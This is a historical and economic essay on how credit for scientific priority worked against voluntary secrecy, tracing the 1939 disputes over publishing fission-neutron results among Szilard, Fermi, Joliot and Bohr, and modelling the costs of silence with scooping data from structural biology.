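# How scientific credit worked against withholding dangerous results, from nuclear fission in 1939 to machine learning

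## Fission, chain reactions and the rule of first publication

Nuclear fission is the splitting of a heavy atomic nucleus into two lighter ones. Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann, chemists in Berlin, found the first evidence of it in uranium in December 1938. Within three months physicists in Paris and New York had shown that a splitting nucleus also releases neutrons, which might split other nuclei. That raised the prospect of nuclear power, and possibly of a bomb, when many of these physicists expected a war with Germany. A few proposed that laboratories outside the dictatorships should agree to stop publishing on the subject. Their attempt collapsed in April 1939, but a better organised one took hold in the United States in June 1940.

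Publication restraint is a researcher's voluntary decision to withhold or delay a result because it could do harm. Researchers who do this risk losing credit for the discovery, since most of it goes to whoever makes the result public first. Physicists knew this in 1939, and researchers in later fields, including machine learning, have faced the same risk. It is harder to say how much this risk explains what happened in 1939, because the physicists had other reasons both to publish and to keep quiet.

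### Why the number of neutrons mattered

A neutron has no electric charge, so the positively charged nucleus does not repel it, and even a slow one can get in. A uranium nucleus that absorbs a neutron may stretch and divide. Frisch (1939), in *Physical Evidence for the Division of Heavy Nuclei under Neutron Bombardment*, likened this to a droplet dividing in two. He gave the energy released as about 200 million electronvolts, whereas burning one atom of carbon releases about four.

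A single fission releases too little energy to notice. Releasing a useful or destructive amount requires a chain reaction, in which the neutrons from one fission cause the next. If each fission releases *ν* neutrons and a fraction *p* of them cause another fission, then each fission leads to *k* = *νp* more, and a single fission leads to *kⁿ* fissions at the *n*th step. The reaction dies out if *k* is below 1, runs steadily if *k* is exactly 1, as in a power reactor, and grows if *k* is above 1. With *k* = 2, eighty steps split about as many nuclei as a kilogram of uranium contains.

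A chain reaction needs more than one neutron per fission, but even that may not be enough, because some neutrons escape through the surface of the uranium and nuclei absorb others without splitting. At two neutrons per fission, half must cause another fission to keep the reaction going, but at three and a half, fewer than three in ten must.

These fission neutrons were difficult to count because an experimenter has to supply neutrons to cause fission, and the few new ones are hard to pick out among those supplied. Szilard and Zinn (1939), in *Instantaneous Emission of Fast Neutrons in the Interaction of Slow Neutrons*, told them apart by speed. They drove neutrons out of a block of beryllium with the gamma rays of radium, slowed them in paraffin wax and let them fall on 2,300 grams of uranium oxide. Their detector, a helium-filled chamber, responded to fast neutrons. It gave about 50 pulses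 a minute with the uranium exposed, but only 5 when the uranium was shielded by a sheet of cadmium, which stops slow neutrons. The other 45 had to come from fast neutrons leaving the uranium.

To convert this to neutrons per fission, they measured the fission rate in the oxide lining of a second chamber in the same position and scaled it up to about 800,000 fissions a minute for the whole sample. After allowing for the small share of neutrons that the helium chamber could detect, they arrived at about two neutrons per fission. They called this a rough estimate and claimed to have established only that the number was on the order of one.

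The historian Weart (1976) notes in *Scientists with a secret* that an estimate of two neutrons per fission made a chain reaction look only barely possible. The Paris group's April 1939 estimate of between three and four, though higher than the true value of about 2.5, persuaded many physicists that the possibility was real. By May, Adler and von Halban (1939), in *Control of the Chain Reaction involved in Fission of the Uranium Nucleus*, were openly discussing the danger that a system rich in uranium might explode. So in March there had been two things to keep secret, the existence of fission neutrons and their number, and the number was still worth keeping secret after their existence was known.

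That spring, physicists pictured a bomb as a mass of many tons of natural uranium. Natural uranium is almost all uranium-238, but slow neutrons split only the rare isotope uranium-235, and nobody had yet thought seriously about separating it in quantity. Niels Bohr, Enrico Fermi and the French all thought a bomb was many years away, if it was possible at all. A reactor seemed nearer. It would need a moderator, a light material that slows neutrons without absorbing many of them, and the search for one produced some of the most sensitive results of 1940.

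### Paris and Columbia

According to Weart, only two laboratories were trying to detect fission neutrons in this way in early 1939, although physicists in both believed that laboratories all over the world were doing the same.

In Paris, Frédéric Joliot led the work with Hans von Halban and the Russian-born Lew Kowarski. Joliot had shared the 1935 Nobel Prize in Chemistry with his wife, Irène Curie. His group went on to work out what a power reactor would require. Physics Today's *France's Oppenheimer* (2025) recounts that the British physicist Patrick Blackett later judged the group to have led the world in thinking about how to harness atomic energy.

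The other laboratory was at Columbia University in New York, where two small teams worked side by side. Fermi, who had just won the Nobel Prize in Physics and had left Italy because its race laws affected his Jewish wife, worked with the graduate student Herbert Anderson. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian with no job or home, worked with Walter Zinn, an instructor at City College. Szilard borrowed $2,000 from an inventor friend to rent a gram of radium and got permission to use the physics department, headed by George Pegram, for three months. Fermi used a different method but borrowed Szilard's neutron source, and the teams shared their results with each other before publishing them.

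Szilard had been thinking about chain reactions since 1933. In his later recollections, *America 1938 through November 1940*, he says that when he heard of fission, he immediately wanted to find out whether it released neutrons. He also wanted the laboratories in America, England and France that might do the same experiment to keep a positive result among themselves, because he feared Germany might build a bomb first. Memories recorded decades later need some caution, but his letter to Joliot of 2 February 1939 already raised the danger of bombs in the hands of "certain governments" and the possibility of withholding publication. Fermi called a chain reaction a remote possibility. When the Columbia physicist Isidor Rabi asked what that meant, Fermi said ten per cent, which Rabi did not consider remote if people might die of it.

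### How a physicist claimed a discovery

Priority is recognition as the first to make a discovery. In 1939 physicists usually secured it with a short letter to *Nature*, the London weekly, or to the American *Physical Review*. The *Physical Review* printed the date it received each full article. Letters ended with a date supplied by their authors. Szilard and Zinn's, for example, is dated 16 March 1939 and appeared in the issue of 15 April. When two groups reported the same thing within weeks, readers could use such dates to judge who had it first.

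The discovery of fission had just strained these habits. Lise Meitner, an Austrian physicist in exile from Berlin, and her nephew Otto Frisch worked out at the turn of the year what Hahn and Strassmann had seen. *Bringing the news of fission to America* (Stuewer, 1985) traces what happened to their claim. Bohr, about to sail for New York, promised Frisch that he would say nothing in America until Frisch and Meitner's letter was in press. He did not mention the promise to his travelling companion Léon Rosenfeld, who told a Princeton journal club about fission on the evening they landed. By the end of January, four American laboratories had detected the fragments of split nuclei, an experiment Frisch had already done in Copenhagen on 13 January.

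Frisch finished two letters to *Nature* on 16 January, but the journal did not print Meitner and Frisch (1939), *Disintegration of Uranium by Neutrons*, until 11 February, and his own experimental letter came out a week later. He told Bohr afterwards that he and Meitner had perhaps not stressed to the editor how much speed mattered. Bohr meanwhile pressed American colleagues to credit the pair, and telephoned to get a fair statement into a circular from Science Service, an American science news agency. He could not stop the newspapers from muddling the story, but he thought physicists would not be misled.

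News releases came out faster than journal papers and could credit the wrong people. On 24 February Science Service announced that Richard Roberts's group at the Carnegie Institution in Washington had seen neutrons coming from uranium. These were delayed neutrons, which the radioactive fragments emit some seconds after fission, in numbers too small to sustain a chain reaction. Yet a release of 16 March described the French discovery of true fission neutrons as a confirmation of Roberts's work, and this error contributed to Joliot's refusal to keep quiet.

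They were all following the priority rule, the custom that most of the credit for a discovery goes to whoever makes it public first. Its classic description is *Priorities in Scientific Discovery* (1957), in which the American sociologist Robert K. Merton asked why scientists had quarrelled so often and so bitterly over who came first. He argued that science as an institution prizes originality, and that scientists who publish a discovery give up control over its use but keep the recognition for having made it, which a rival's claim threatens. He thought vanity was not a good enough explanation, since modest people and bystanders with nothing to gain also took part in these disputes. Economists have since studied the custom's effect on disclosure. Barba Navaretti, Dasgupta and colleagues (1996) treat it as an incentive to disclose knowledge that then becomes a public good.

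The rule rewards making a result public, but when two papers are close, the dates the journals received them can decide who gets credit. A journal can record that date weeks before any reader sees the paper, and physicists who wanted credit for a result while keeping it secret would try to use that interval.

### Two kinds of silence

Scientists who followed the priority rule had always kept some secrets. They commonly held back a new result until it was ready to print, so that it would not spread in distorted form and no rival could use a hint to reach the next result first. Bohr's promise to Frisch was an example of this kind of secrecy, which is usually brief and protects the researcher's claim to the result.

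A researcher who withholds a result because it is dangerous puts the claim to it at risk for as long as the silence lasts, and nobody can say when the danger will have passed. Outsiders can find it hard to distinguish this restraint from the ordinary caution of a scientist with something to claim. In late January 1939 a telegram from Halban arrived at Columbia for the physicist George Placzek. A secretary opened it by mistake, and Szilard, as he remembered it, learned that it read "Joliot's experiments secret". He took this for ordinary caution and guessed that the subject was fission. The guess was slightly premature, since Joliot had not begun his fission experiments when Placzek left Paris, and it remains unclear what the telegram referred to. But the guess prompted Szilard to write to Joliot and raise the idea of withholding results because they were dangerous.

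In January, Bohr had kept quiet to protect Meitner and Frisch's credit. In the spring he agreed to go along with Szilard's plan to withhold fission results, although he doubted that fission would make a bomb and doubted even more that physicists could keep important results from military experts.

### Dates, January 1939 to June 1940

The sources disagree on a few dates, including that of the first French letter in *Nature*. Weart gives 16 March 1939, a Thursday, but *Nature* came out on Saturdays, as the fission letters of 11, 18 and 25 February and the second French letter of 22 April show. The issue date must be 18 March. The Science Service release about the letter is dated the 16th, which probably caused the confusion. The Columbia physicists therefore sent off their own papers two days before the French result was in print.

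According to the official American history, Smyth's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes* (1945), the physicist Gregory Breit proposed a censorship committee at a meeting in April 1940. Weart dates Breit's initiative to about the beginning of June. Both could be right if Breit made the proposal in April and wrote to journal editors in June.

| Date | Event | Account |
|---|---|---|
| 7 January 1939 | Hahn and Strassmann's paper reaches Copenhagen; Bohr leaves for New York | Stuewer |
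| 16 January | Frisch finishes two letters to *Nature*; Rosenfeld tells Princeton physicists about fission | Stuewer |
| 25–31 January | Four American laboratories detect fission fragments | Stuewer |
| 2 February | Szilard writes to Joliot about possible secrecy | Weart |
| 4 February | Fermi tells Joliot that he is working on fission, and does not mention secrecy | Weart |
| 11 and 18 February | *Nature* prints Meitner and Frisch's letter, then Frisch's | Stuewer |
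| 24 February | Science Service announces Roberts's delayed neutrons | Weart |
| 3 March | Szilard and Zinn detect fission neutrons | Szilard's recollections |
| 15 March | German troops invade what is left of Czechoslovakia | Weart |
| 16 March | The Columbia physicists send their papers to the *Physical Review* | Weart |
| 18 March | *Nature* prints the first French letter: fission releases neutrons | Weart, date corrected |
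| About 19 March | Fermi, Szilard and Edward Teller agree to ask for a delay in printing | Weart |
| 31 March | A telegram asks the French to delay printing as well | Weart |
| 5–7 April | Joliot declines; his group sends *Nature* a second letter | Weart |
| 15 April | The *Physical Review* prints Szilard and Zinn's letter: about two neutrons per fission | Szilard and Zinn |
| 22 April | *Nature* prints the second French letter: three to four neutrons per fission | Weart |
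| September | War begins; scientists in France, Germany and Britain withhold fission papers | Weart |
| 21 October | President Roosevelt's Uranium Committee meets for the first time | Smyth |
| February 1940 | Szilard sends the *Physical Review* a paper on reactors and asks it not to print yet | Weart |
| 27 or 28 April | The Uranium Committee meets; an admiral suggests that physicists censor themselves | Weart (27th), Smyth (28th) |
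| April to June | Breit proposes a censorship committee and writes to journal editors | Smyth, Weart |
| Spring | Pegram asks Fermi to keep secret a measurement showing that carbon would serve as a moderator | Weart |
| Late May | Louis Turner of Princeton sends Szilard a paper predicting the element later named plutonium, then agrees to delay it | Weart |
| 15 June | The *Physical Review* prints a letter from Berkeley on neptunium, the first step towards plutonium; physicists protest | Weart |

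## Why a race for priority makes silence costly

A laboratory that keeps a finished result to itself can lose credit in two ways. A rival may publish the same result first and take most of the recognition. Even if no rival does, the credit arrives late, perhaps after a post has gone to someone else or a committee has awarded all its grants. A sealed deposit or a journal's received date can reduce the first loss but not the second.

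### Putting a figure on silence

Suppose a laboratory withholds a result for *T* months, while rivals reach it at an average rate of *λ* a month and publish at once. If the risk is the same every month, the laboratory's chance of being overtaken is 1 − e^(−*λT*). With several rivals, *λ* is the sum of their rates, so every laboratory that joins the race raises the risk. The philosopher Remco Heesen makes the same assumption about waiting times in *Communism and the Incentive to Share in Science* (2017), and cites evidence that it fits scientists' output well, including that of nineteenth-century physicists. It fits less well just after a famous discovery, when many laboratories start the same experiment together and are likely to finish about the same time.

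Let *V* be the credit for being first and *s* the share of it that a second finisher keeps. A laboratory that a rival overtakes then loses (1 − *s*)*V*, unless its peers accept a deposited date as proof that it had the result first. Let *d* be the probability that they do. Late credit also loses value at a rate *ρ* a month, which multiplies whatever remains by e^(−*ρT*). On average, the laboratory keeps

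*V* · e^(−*ρT*) · [1 − (1 − *s*)(1 − *d*)(1 − e^(−*λT*))]

Suppose, using invented numbers, that *λ* is 0.5 (one rival every two months on average), *T* is six months, *s* is 0.45 and *ρ* is 0.02. The chance of being overtaken is then 95 per cent.

| Deposit | Credit kept | Lost by being overtaken | Lost by waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (*d* = 0) | 0.42*V* | 0.46*V* | 0.11*V* |
| Peers probably honour it (*d* = 0.8) | 0.79*V* | 0.09*V* | 0.11*V* |
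| Peers certainly honour it (*d* = 1) | 0.89*V* | 0 | 0.11*V* |

In a six-month silence, the deposit matters far more than the delay. The delay becomes more important over longer periods, because a laboratory that is overtaken loses at most 1 − *s* of the credit, while the loss from waiting keeps growing. At 2 per cent a month, even a laboratory with a perfect deposit loses half its credit in just under three years.

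Scientists deciding whether to keep quiet have to guess *λ*, and guessing too high can make them greatly overestimate what they would lose by silence. If *λ* in the illustration were 0.05 instead of 0.5, a laboratory with no deposit would keep 0.76*V* instead of 0.42*V*. The physicists in Paris and New York, who imagined rivals all over the world in early 1939, probably guessed much too high.

### Publish or hold

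Rivals can also agree to keep quiet, which the formula leaves out because it treats them as a fixed hazard. Suppose two laboratories get the same result simultaneously, and each must publish it or hold it. The numbers are again invented. A laboratory that publishes alone gets 10 units of credit, and the one that held gets 4.5. If both publish, they share the discovery and get 7 each. If both hold, they publish together later and get 6 each. Each then also gets a benefit *B*, the value it places on keeping the result out of dangerous hands, which is lost if either laboratory publishes now.

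| One laboratory's payoff | If the other publishes | If the other holds |
|---|---|---|
| It publishes | 7 | 10 |
| It holds | 4.5 | 6 + *B* |

If *B* is below 1, both laboratories would rather publish, so they have no reason to make a pact. If *B* is between 1 and 4, they face a prisoner's dilemma in which each does better by publishing, whatever the other does, although both would do better if both withheld their results. Trust cannot solve this, because a laboratory that is certain the other will stay silent still gains by publishing. The pact needs a penalty for breaking it or some other change in the payoffs.

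If *B* is above 4, the laboratories are in what game theorists call a stag hunt. Each prefers to hold if the other holds and to publish if the other publishes, so its choice depends on how confident it is that the other will hold. With *B* at 5, a laboratory that believes the other will hold with probability *p* expects 11*p* + 4.5(1 − *p*) from silence and 10*p* + 7(1 − *p*) from publishing. Silence is better only if *p* is above about 71 per cent.

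A larger pact is more fragile because any member can break the secret. If the payoffs stay the same, each laboratory must be 71 per cent sure that all the others will keep silent. If nine partners are each 95 per cent likely to keep silent, independently of one another, the chance that all nine will do so is only 63 per cent. A single partner whom the others think only two-thirds likely to keep silent can undo the pact, even if they are certain of everyone else. A member who trusts that partner completely still has to worry that the others do not.

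A deposit protects the laboratory that keeps its word and reduces what the other can gain by breaking it. Suppose there is a 0.8 probability that peers honour the silent laboratory's deposit date and treat the two laboratories as joint discoverers, with 7 units each. A laboratory that stays silent alone now expects 6.5 units instead of 4.5, and one that publishes alone expects 7.6 instead of 10. With *B* at 5, the confidence each laboratory needs in the other's silence falls from 71 to about 13 per cent. With *B* at 2, the prisoner's dilemma becomes a problem of mutual assurance, because joint silence is worth 8 units and breaking it only 7.6.

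Economists have more often applied the prisoner's dilemma to the opposite problem, in which scientists share too little. An article on the economics site VoxEU describes two scientists deciding whether to give each other materials such as a cell line. Both would benefit from sharing, but neither shares unless they expect to face the same choice often. Repeated dealings do less to sustain an agreement to withhold results, because one publication reveals the secret permanently and the other members can only retaliate over a later result.

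### Why coming second might earn nothing

Theorists have often assumed that *s* is zero, so the winner takes all the credit. The economists Partha Dasgupta and Paul David examined how rewards for priority fit with the norm of disclosure in *Information Disclosure and the Economics of Science and Technology* (1985). Their *Toward a new economics of science* (1994) offered a reason for the winner's large reward. Hill and Stein (2025) summarise that reason in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* as a problem of verification. Once a result is in print, a team that reports it later cannot prove that it would have succeeded without the first paper. Society might do better to share the credit among teams that worked in parallel, but nobody can reliably tell whether a later team made the discovery independently or copied it.

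If this is the main reason, a trustworthy date should largely remove it. A sealed document deposited before the rival's paper appeared would give the second team the proof it lacks.

The philosopher Michael Strevens gives a different explanation in *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science* (2003). He regards the rule as a way of distributing effort among research programmes so that society benefits as much as possible. A second team adds little by making the same discovery again, so it makes sense to reward scientists for work that is likely to succeed first. On this view, a second finisher earns little even when everyone accepts that the work was independent. Unless peers regard silence itself as a service, they also have less reason to honour the date on which a withheld result was deposited, because a discoverer who kept silent gave society nothing to use.

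Romero (2017), in *Novelty versus Replicability*, objects that Strevens's defence depends on strong assumptions about whether findings can be replicated, and questions those assumptions using evidence from studies of science. If first reports are often wrong, a second independent result is worth having. For example, the Columbia and Paris counts of fission neutrons erred in opposite directions, so physicists learned more from having both.

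### What overtaken teams lose

The economists Hill and Stein measured the penalty for coming second. They used the Protein Data Bank, a public archive of the three-dimensional structures of proteins and other large biological molecules. Nearly all journals require a team to deposit its structure there before publishing its paper. The archive records the date of deposit but keeps the structure confidential until publication, usually two to six months later.

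Hill and Stein used these dates to look for races, including ones the competitors themselves may not have known about, in which two or more teams had deposited the same or a very similar protein before any of them released it. They found 1,611 between 1999 and 2017, and counted the first team to release as the winner. The losers had all finished their work before the winner's structure became public, so comparing them with the winners comes close to isolating the reward for being first. Winners were somewhat more likely to come from leading universities, but adjusting for such differences hardly changed the results.

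Over five years, the losing papers received 21 per cent fewer citations than the winning ones. They were also 20 per cent less likely to appear in a top-ten journal and 2.6 percentage points less likely to appear at all. Measured by citations, *s* is therefore about 0.79. Hill and Stein also report that the losing paper gets 44 per cent of the pair's combined citations, where an equal split would be 50 per cent.

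Editors' decisions account for most of the citation penalty for losing a race. When Hill and Stein compared papers in the same journal, the gap in citations shrank to 4 per cent. Leading journals printed some papers that had lost the race, but 90 per cent of these were already under review when the rival structure came out.

The penalty also grows with the delay. Papers whose structures came out within a month of the winner's lost almost nothing, while those that followed eight months later lost about half their citations. Teams partly choose how quickly to follow, so the delay may not be the only cause. Even so, a laboratory that submits a finished manuscript as soon as a rival publishes may lose less than the average, while one that stays silent could lose much more.

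The risk of staying silent also depends on reputation, and is greater for people without an established name. Hill and Stein divided teams into high and low reputation by the citations their records and institutions would predict. When a high-reputation team beat a low-reputation one, it received 65 per cent of their combined citations, but when a low-reputation team won, it received only 46 per cent. The loser's credit relative to the winner's, *s*, was therefore about 0.54 when the low-reputation team lost and about 1.17 when the high-reputation team lost.

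A scientist can also lose more than citations to one paper. In the five years after a race, scientists on losing teams received 20 per cent fewer citations to their other new work. Those within seven years of their first publication received 34 per cent fewer, and were 12 per cent less likely to publish again in the life and medical sciences during those five years.

Scientists expect to lose more credit to a rival than they actually do. Hill and Stein asked 822 structural biologists to imagine that a rival had just published their result in *Science*. On average they expected 41 citations for every 100 the winner received, which puts *s* at 0.41. They also put the chance of being overtaken between submission and publication at 27 per cent, whereas the archive's records gave 3 per cent overall and 8 per cent for the most comparable projects. With no deposit, the six-month silence in the illustration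 would leave a laboratory with 0.71*V* at the measured value of *s*, but only 0.39*V* at the value scientists expect. The value they expect better predicts what they will do, since they decide before they know the outcome.

These figures also bear on Dasgupta and David's explanation. Every losing team in the main sample had a dated record showing that it had finished before the winner's structure came out, but these teams still lost a fifth of their citations. Proof of independent work was not enough, because structural biologists treat the release date as establishing priority and editors have no general custom of honouring the deposit date. Among teams that a rival overtook before they had deposited, the gap was 28 per cent, so lacking such a record may increase the loss. That comparison is less secure, because those teams had time to change their projects and some gave up.

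Nobody has comparable figures for nuclear physics in 1939. The number of neutrons released in fission, like the structure of a protein, has one right answer, which makes a second paper easy to ignore. But citation counts in structural biology don't measure what a physicist at the time would have lost in jobs, funding or prizes.

### Competition and haste

Fear of being overtaken also affects how scientists work before they publish. *Race to the Bottom* (Hill and Stein, 2025) begins with a model in which researchers can improve a project by spending longer on it, but each extra day brings a risk that a rival will publish first. Promising projects attract more competitors, so the model implies that scientists will rush the most important work.

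To test this, they predicted how many citations each protein's structure would attract, based on what researchers would have known about the protein beforehand. Proteins near the top of this ranking were 60 per cent more likely to be in a race than those near the bottom, and teams finished their structures more than two months faster. Those structures scored about 0.7 standard deviations lower on technical measures of quality, such as how finely the X-ray data resolved the molecule.

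To check whether promising proteins have poorer-quality structures simply because they are harder to solve, Hill and Stein looked at structural-genomics groups, which are publicly funded to cover as wide a range of structures as possible and publish only about a fifth of them in journals. The link between promise and poor quality was weaker in these groups, as expected if competition for credit is part of the cause. In a survey experiment covering several sciences, researchers also said they would work faster and do fewer quality checks when told that a project was very competitive.

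This makes restraint hardest for the results that most need it. An important result draws more rivals, which raises *λ*, and brings more credit, which raises *V*. A researcher who stops to consider whether the result is dangerous, or to consult other laboratories, loses time just as one who stops to check the data does.

### Whether credit alone makes scientists share

Scientists also have to decide whether to share partial results, and philosophers disagree about whether credit encourages them to do so. Merton called the norm that scientists should share their findings "communism", and Heesen cites surveys in which more than 90 per cent of scientists recognise it. According to Heesen, Strevens argued in 2017 that credit gives scientists a reason to publish a finished discovery but to keep their data, methods and ideas secret until then. On his account, sharing them earlier would be a prisoner's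 dilemma that only a norm or agreement could solve. Jiang, Thursby and Thursby likewise hold that rewards for priority limit the disclosure of preliminary ideas.

Heesen replies that scientists can often claim credit for the steps along the way. In his model, several scientists work through the same stages in order. A scientist who completes a stage can publish it and take the credit, or keep it secret and get a head start on the next. He concludes that scientists do better by publishing as long as the credit for each stage is proportional to its difficulty.

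Suppose two equally fast scientists are racing through two equally hard stages, each worth one unit of credit to whoever publishes it first, and one of them has just finished the first stage. If she publishes, she gets one unit and an even chance of the second, for an average of 1.5. If she keeps her result secret, she has an even chance of finishing the second stage before her rival finishes the first, which would earn her both units. Otherwise, the rival publishes the first stage and she has only an even chance of the second unit. Secrecy therefore earns her an average of 1.25 units, so she does better to publish.

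The answer changes if the final stage brings much more credit than its difficulty warrants. If it is worth four units, a scientist who publishes the first stage gets 3 units on average, and one who keeps it secret gets 3.5. Heesen mentions the laser, whose theory Arthur Schawlow and Charles Townes published before anyone had built one. Their paper spurred on other teams, which was at least part of the reason Schawlow and Townes lost the race to build the first working device. Heesen also assumes that a second finisher gets no credit. If *s* is nearer to 0.79, a scientist who keeps a stage secret and is beaten to publication still gets much of the credit, and so has less reason to hurry.

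Showing that fission releases neutrons and measuring how many were both publishable steps towards a chain reaction. By Heesen's reasoning, each laboratory had a reason to publish each step as soon as it could. A physicist who thought a working reactor would bring far more credit might have kept the early steps secret for selfish reasons, and to an outsider this would have looked much like restraint. But Strevens and Heesen disagree only about unfinished work. On both accounts, a scientist with a complete result should publish it.

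### The case for the priority rule

The priority rule makes dangerous results hard to withhold, but it is also one of the main reasons scientists disclose their work. Without the recognition that publication brings, they might well keep harmless and useful findings secret too.

The history of the Protein Data Bank partly supports this argument. The prospect of credit led crystallographers to disclose enough to claim a discovery, but often no more. They published papers, but many were reluctant to hand over the underlying structural data, which brought little credit and could help their rivals. Hill and Stein recount that the archive appealed to crystallographers directly, cajoled them in public and held prize drawings. From the early 1990s most journals made deposit a condition of publication.

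A milder reform is to keep the reward for disclosure and reduce the penalty for coming second. *PLoS Biology* announced in 2018 that it would consider manuscripts that confirm or extend a recently published study. Tiokhin, Yan and Morgan (2021), in *Competition for priority harms the reliability of science, but reforms can help*, simulated competing scientists and found that larger rewards for second results reduced the harm that racing did to research quality. Such a reform would also mean that laboratories lose less by staying silent. In the illustration, raising *s* from 0.45 to 0.79 protects a laboratory with no deposit about as well as a deposit that its peers honour six times in ten, although the loss from delay itself stays the same.

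## What credit and careers meant to the physicists

### Keeping quiet for Frisch and Meitner

Bohr kept quiet about fission in January 1939 to protect Frisch and Meitner's credit, but the news got out on the day he reached America. Stuewer uses the physicists' letters to trace how this happened. Bohr left Copenhagen with two typed pages of Frisch and Meitner's draft, believing that Frisch would send the finished letter to *Nature* at once. During the crossing, he and Rosenfeld worked out why a uranium nucleus should split so readily, and Rosenfeld gathered that the letter had already been sent. Rosenfeld didn't know that Bohr had promised Frisch to keep quiet, so he told the Princeton journal club about fission when John Wheeler, who ran it, asked if he had anything to report. Barschall (1987), in *Reminiscences of the Early Days of Fission*, remembers being in the audience and the immediate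 impact of the news. Rabi was also there and took the news back to Columbia.

When Bohr arrived at Princeton, he found no message from Frisch. On 20 January he wrote a note on the theory of fission, but he posted it to Copenhagen instead of sending it to *Nature*. He asked Frisch to have the institute's secretary forward it to the journal only if Hahn's paper was out and Frisch and Meitner's letter had already been submitted. Frisch did not write until 22 January. He later explained that he had not thought his experiment very important, since it only confirmed a discovery already made, and that a cable would have seemed immodest. His letter did not arrive until 2 February, after the American detections.

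Hahn and Strassmann's paper had reached Princeton by 20 January, and any good physicist who read it might now find Frisch and Meitner's explanation independently and publish it. Bohr had kept quiet to protect their credit for that explanation, and he now began to talk for the same reason. On 26 January he and Fermi discussed fission at a conference in Washington, and he insisted to everyone concerned that no public account of the new experiments could legitimately appear without mentioning Frisch and Meitner. He told Frisch that, for Frisch's own sake, he could not have withheld the information any longer. He also hoped that his note to *Nature* would clear up the confusion about the history of the discovery, and on 7 February he set out that history again in a letter to the *Physical Review*.

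Frisch and Meitner kept their credit mainly because Bohr, the most respected nuclear theorist in the world, vouched for them. A less well-connected pair would have had only the dates on their letters to support their claim. The episode also showed how quickly a secret loses its value once someone else publishes a related result. Fermi made the same argument in March, when Szilard wanted to keep fission neutrons secret.

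### Two letters to Joliot

Szilard's letter of 2 February to Joliot is often described as a request for secrecy, and he later remembered it that way too. In a covering note he later placed with it, he wrote that he had suggested that Joliot help keep any positive results secret. In an earlier printing of his recollections, in *The Intellectual Migration*, he says he told Joliot that he personally felt nothing should be published if uranium proved to emit neutrons.

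The letter itself, in the file of papers that Joliot and Szilard exchanged, is much more tentative. Szilard wrote that he was sending it only because there was a remote possibility that he would have to send a cable in some weeks, and the letter would help Joliot understand it. Physicists in New York were discussing whether to keep the subject out of the journals and ask colleagues in England and France to do the same, but they had not decided. Szilard hoped that fission would release too few neutrons to worry about. He added that Americans would take Joliot's opinion seriously if Joliot decided that some things should stay unpublished.

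He also told Joliot two things that mattered later. One was that everyone in America had so far been discreet enough to keep the idea out of the newspapers, which stopped being true on 24 February. The other was that Fermi was running the experiments at Columbia and might get reliable results first.

Fermi wrote to Joliot two days later. According to Weart, he said that he was trying to understand what happened in uranium fission, as he supposed every nuclear physics laboratory was, and asked Joliot to help another Italian refugee. He did not mention secrecy or give any sign that he might withhold results. Joliot had now learned from both men that Fermi was a competitor, and Weart thinks the French had every reason to believe that Fermi would publish first if they waited.

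No cable came in February or the first half of March, and the group sent its evidence for fission neutrons to *Nature* without waiting for one. Kowarski testified in March 1967, before the Patent Compensation Board of the US Atomic Energy Commission, that they "considered that probably the whole idea was abandoned. We simply published." Because the hearing was about payment for patents, he may well have wanted the French work to look prompt and independent. But records from 1939 support him on this point, since the group complained that April that the promised cable had never arrived. Their first letter to *Nature* is therefore not evidence that they put credit ahead of a request for restraint, because nobody had yet made one.

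### How close the race was

Frisch had already beaten Joliot to one discovery that winter, detecting fission fragments thirteen days before him. In the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Lew Kowarski's Interview*, Kowarski told the writer Stephane Groueff in November 1964 that Joliot read Hahn and Strassmann's paper on 16 January and detected the fragments ten days later with very simple equipment. When Kowarski congratulated him on a first-rate discovery, Joliot replied that it was amusing, but that he was quite sure somebody had already made it elsewhere.

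Irène Joliot-Curie had also come close to the discovery. In 1938 she found a radioactive product of uranium that behaved almost exactly like the element lanthanum. Hahn set out to prove her wrong and purified the product further. In the second part of the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History interview, Kowarski explains that it then turned out to be lanthanum itself, mixed with another substance. A uranium nucleus could produce such a light element only by breaking apart. Joliot certainly knew how little time a discoverer might have, though Kowarski does not claim that these near misses made him more anxious to publish.

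The search for fission neutrons was just as close. The Paris group ran two experiments in parallel, one looking for an increase in the number of neutrons when uranium was present, the other for neutrons too fast to have come from the source. Kowarski put the first result eight days ahead of Fermi's and the second eight days behind it. His dates should be treated with some caution, since he also told Groueff that Frisch had his first result by the time Bohr sailed, when Frisch got it six days later. But even if Kowarski's intervals are only roughly right, they qualify the idea that the French greatly exaggerated the risk of losing their priority, because their one serious rival was only days behind them.

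### Principle and pressure at Columbia

Fermi's first response to the idea of secrecy was "Nuts!", and he explained to Rabi and Szilard that a chain reaction was unlikely. Szilard thought they both wanted to be conservative, but to Fermi this meant playing down the chance of a chain reaction, while to Szilard it meant assuming one would happen and taking precautions.

By the middle of March, Fermi and Szilard had both seen the neutrons from fission, and Fermi now objected to secrecy on principle. According to Weart's summary of Szilard's memory of their meeting with Teller in Washington, Fermi was repelled by secrecy and held that publication was basic to scientific morality. Teller and Szilard disagreed. After a long discussion, Fermi said that this was a democracy and that he would abide by the majority's wish. He arranged for the *Physical Review* to delay publishing the Columbia papers.

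Credit does not appear among Fermi's reasons in any of these accounts. He had a Nobel Prize and a post at Columbia, and one more letter to the *Physical Review* would have made little difference to his career. But others in America were thinking about credit. At the end of March, Eugene Wigner, a Hungarian physicist at Princeton and an ally of Szilard's, asked the Cambridge theorist Paul Dirac to help win British support for a delay. Wigner explained that Americans were very willing to cooperate, but realised that their interests as scientists might suffer if they alone kept quiet. This is among the clearest statements from 1939 that silence could hurt scientists professionally, and it is more credible because Wigner was arguing for silence.

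The French letter in *Nature* tested Fermi's promise. He, Szilard and Teller were still in Washington when they learned of it, and Fermi said there was no longer a secret to keep. Szilard answered that the French had published only the first step, since nobody had yet published the number of neutrons per fission. He argued that if Columbia kept withholding its papers, Joliot would have to agree to withhold his too, because Columbia would know his results without his knowing Columbia's.

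Szilard hoped to make publishing a handicap, so that a laboratory that wanted to make the next discovery would choose secrecy for its own advantage. The threat of losing American results had some force, because Paris and Columbia used and cited each other's work in 1939, in what Kowarski later called "a kind of collaboration by publication". But the threat could only work slowly, and the French did not depend on Columbia for the result that mattered most. They had their own estimate of the number of fission neutrons ready by 7 April. Until Joliot began to miss the American results, Columbia would have had to watch him take the credit for establishing the number of these neutrons as well as their existence.

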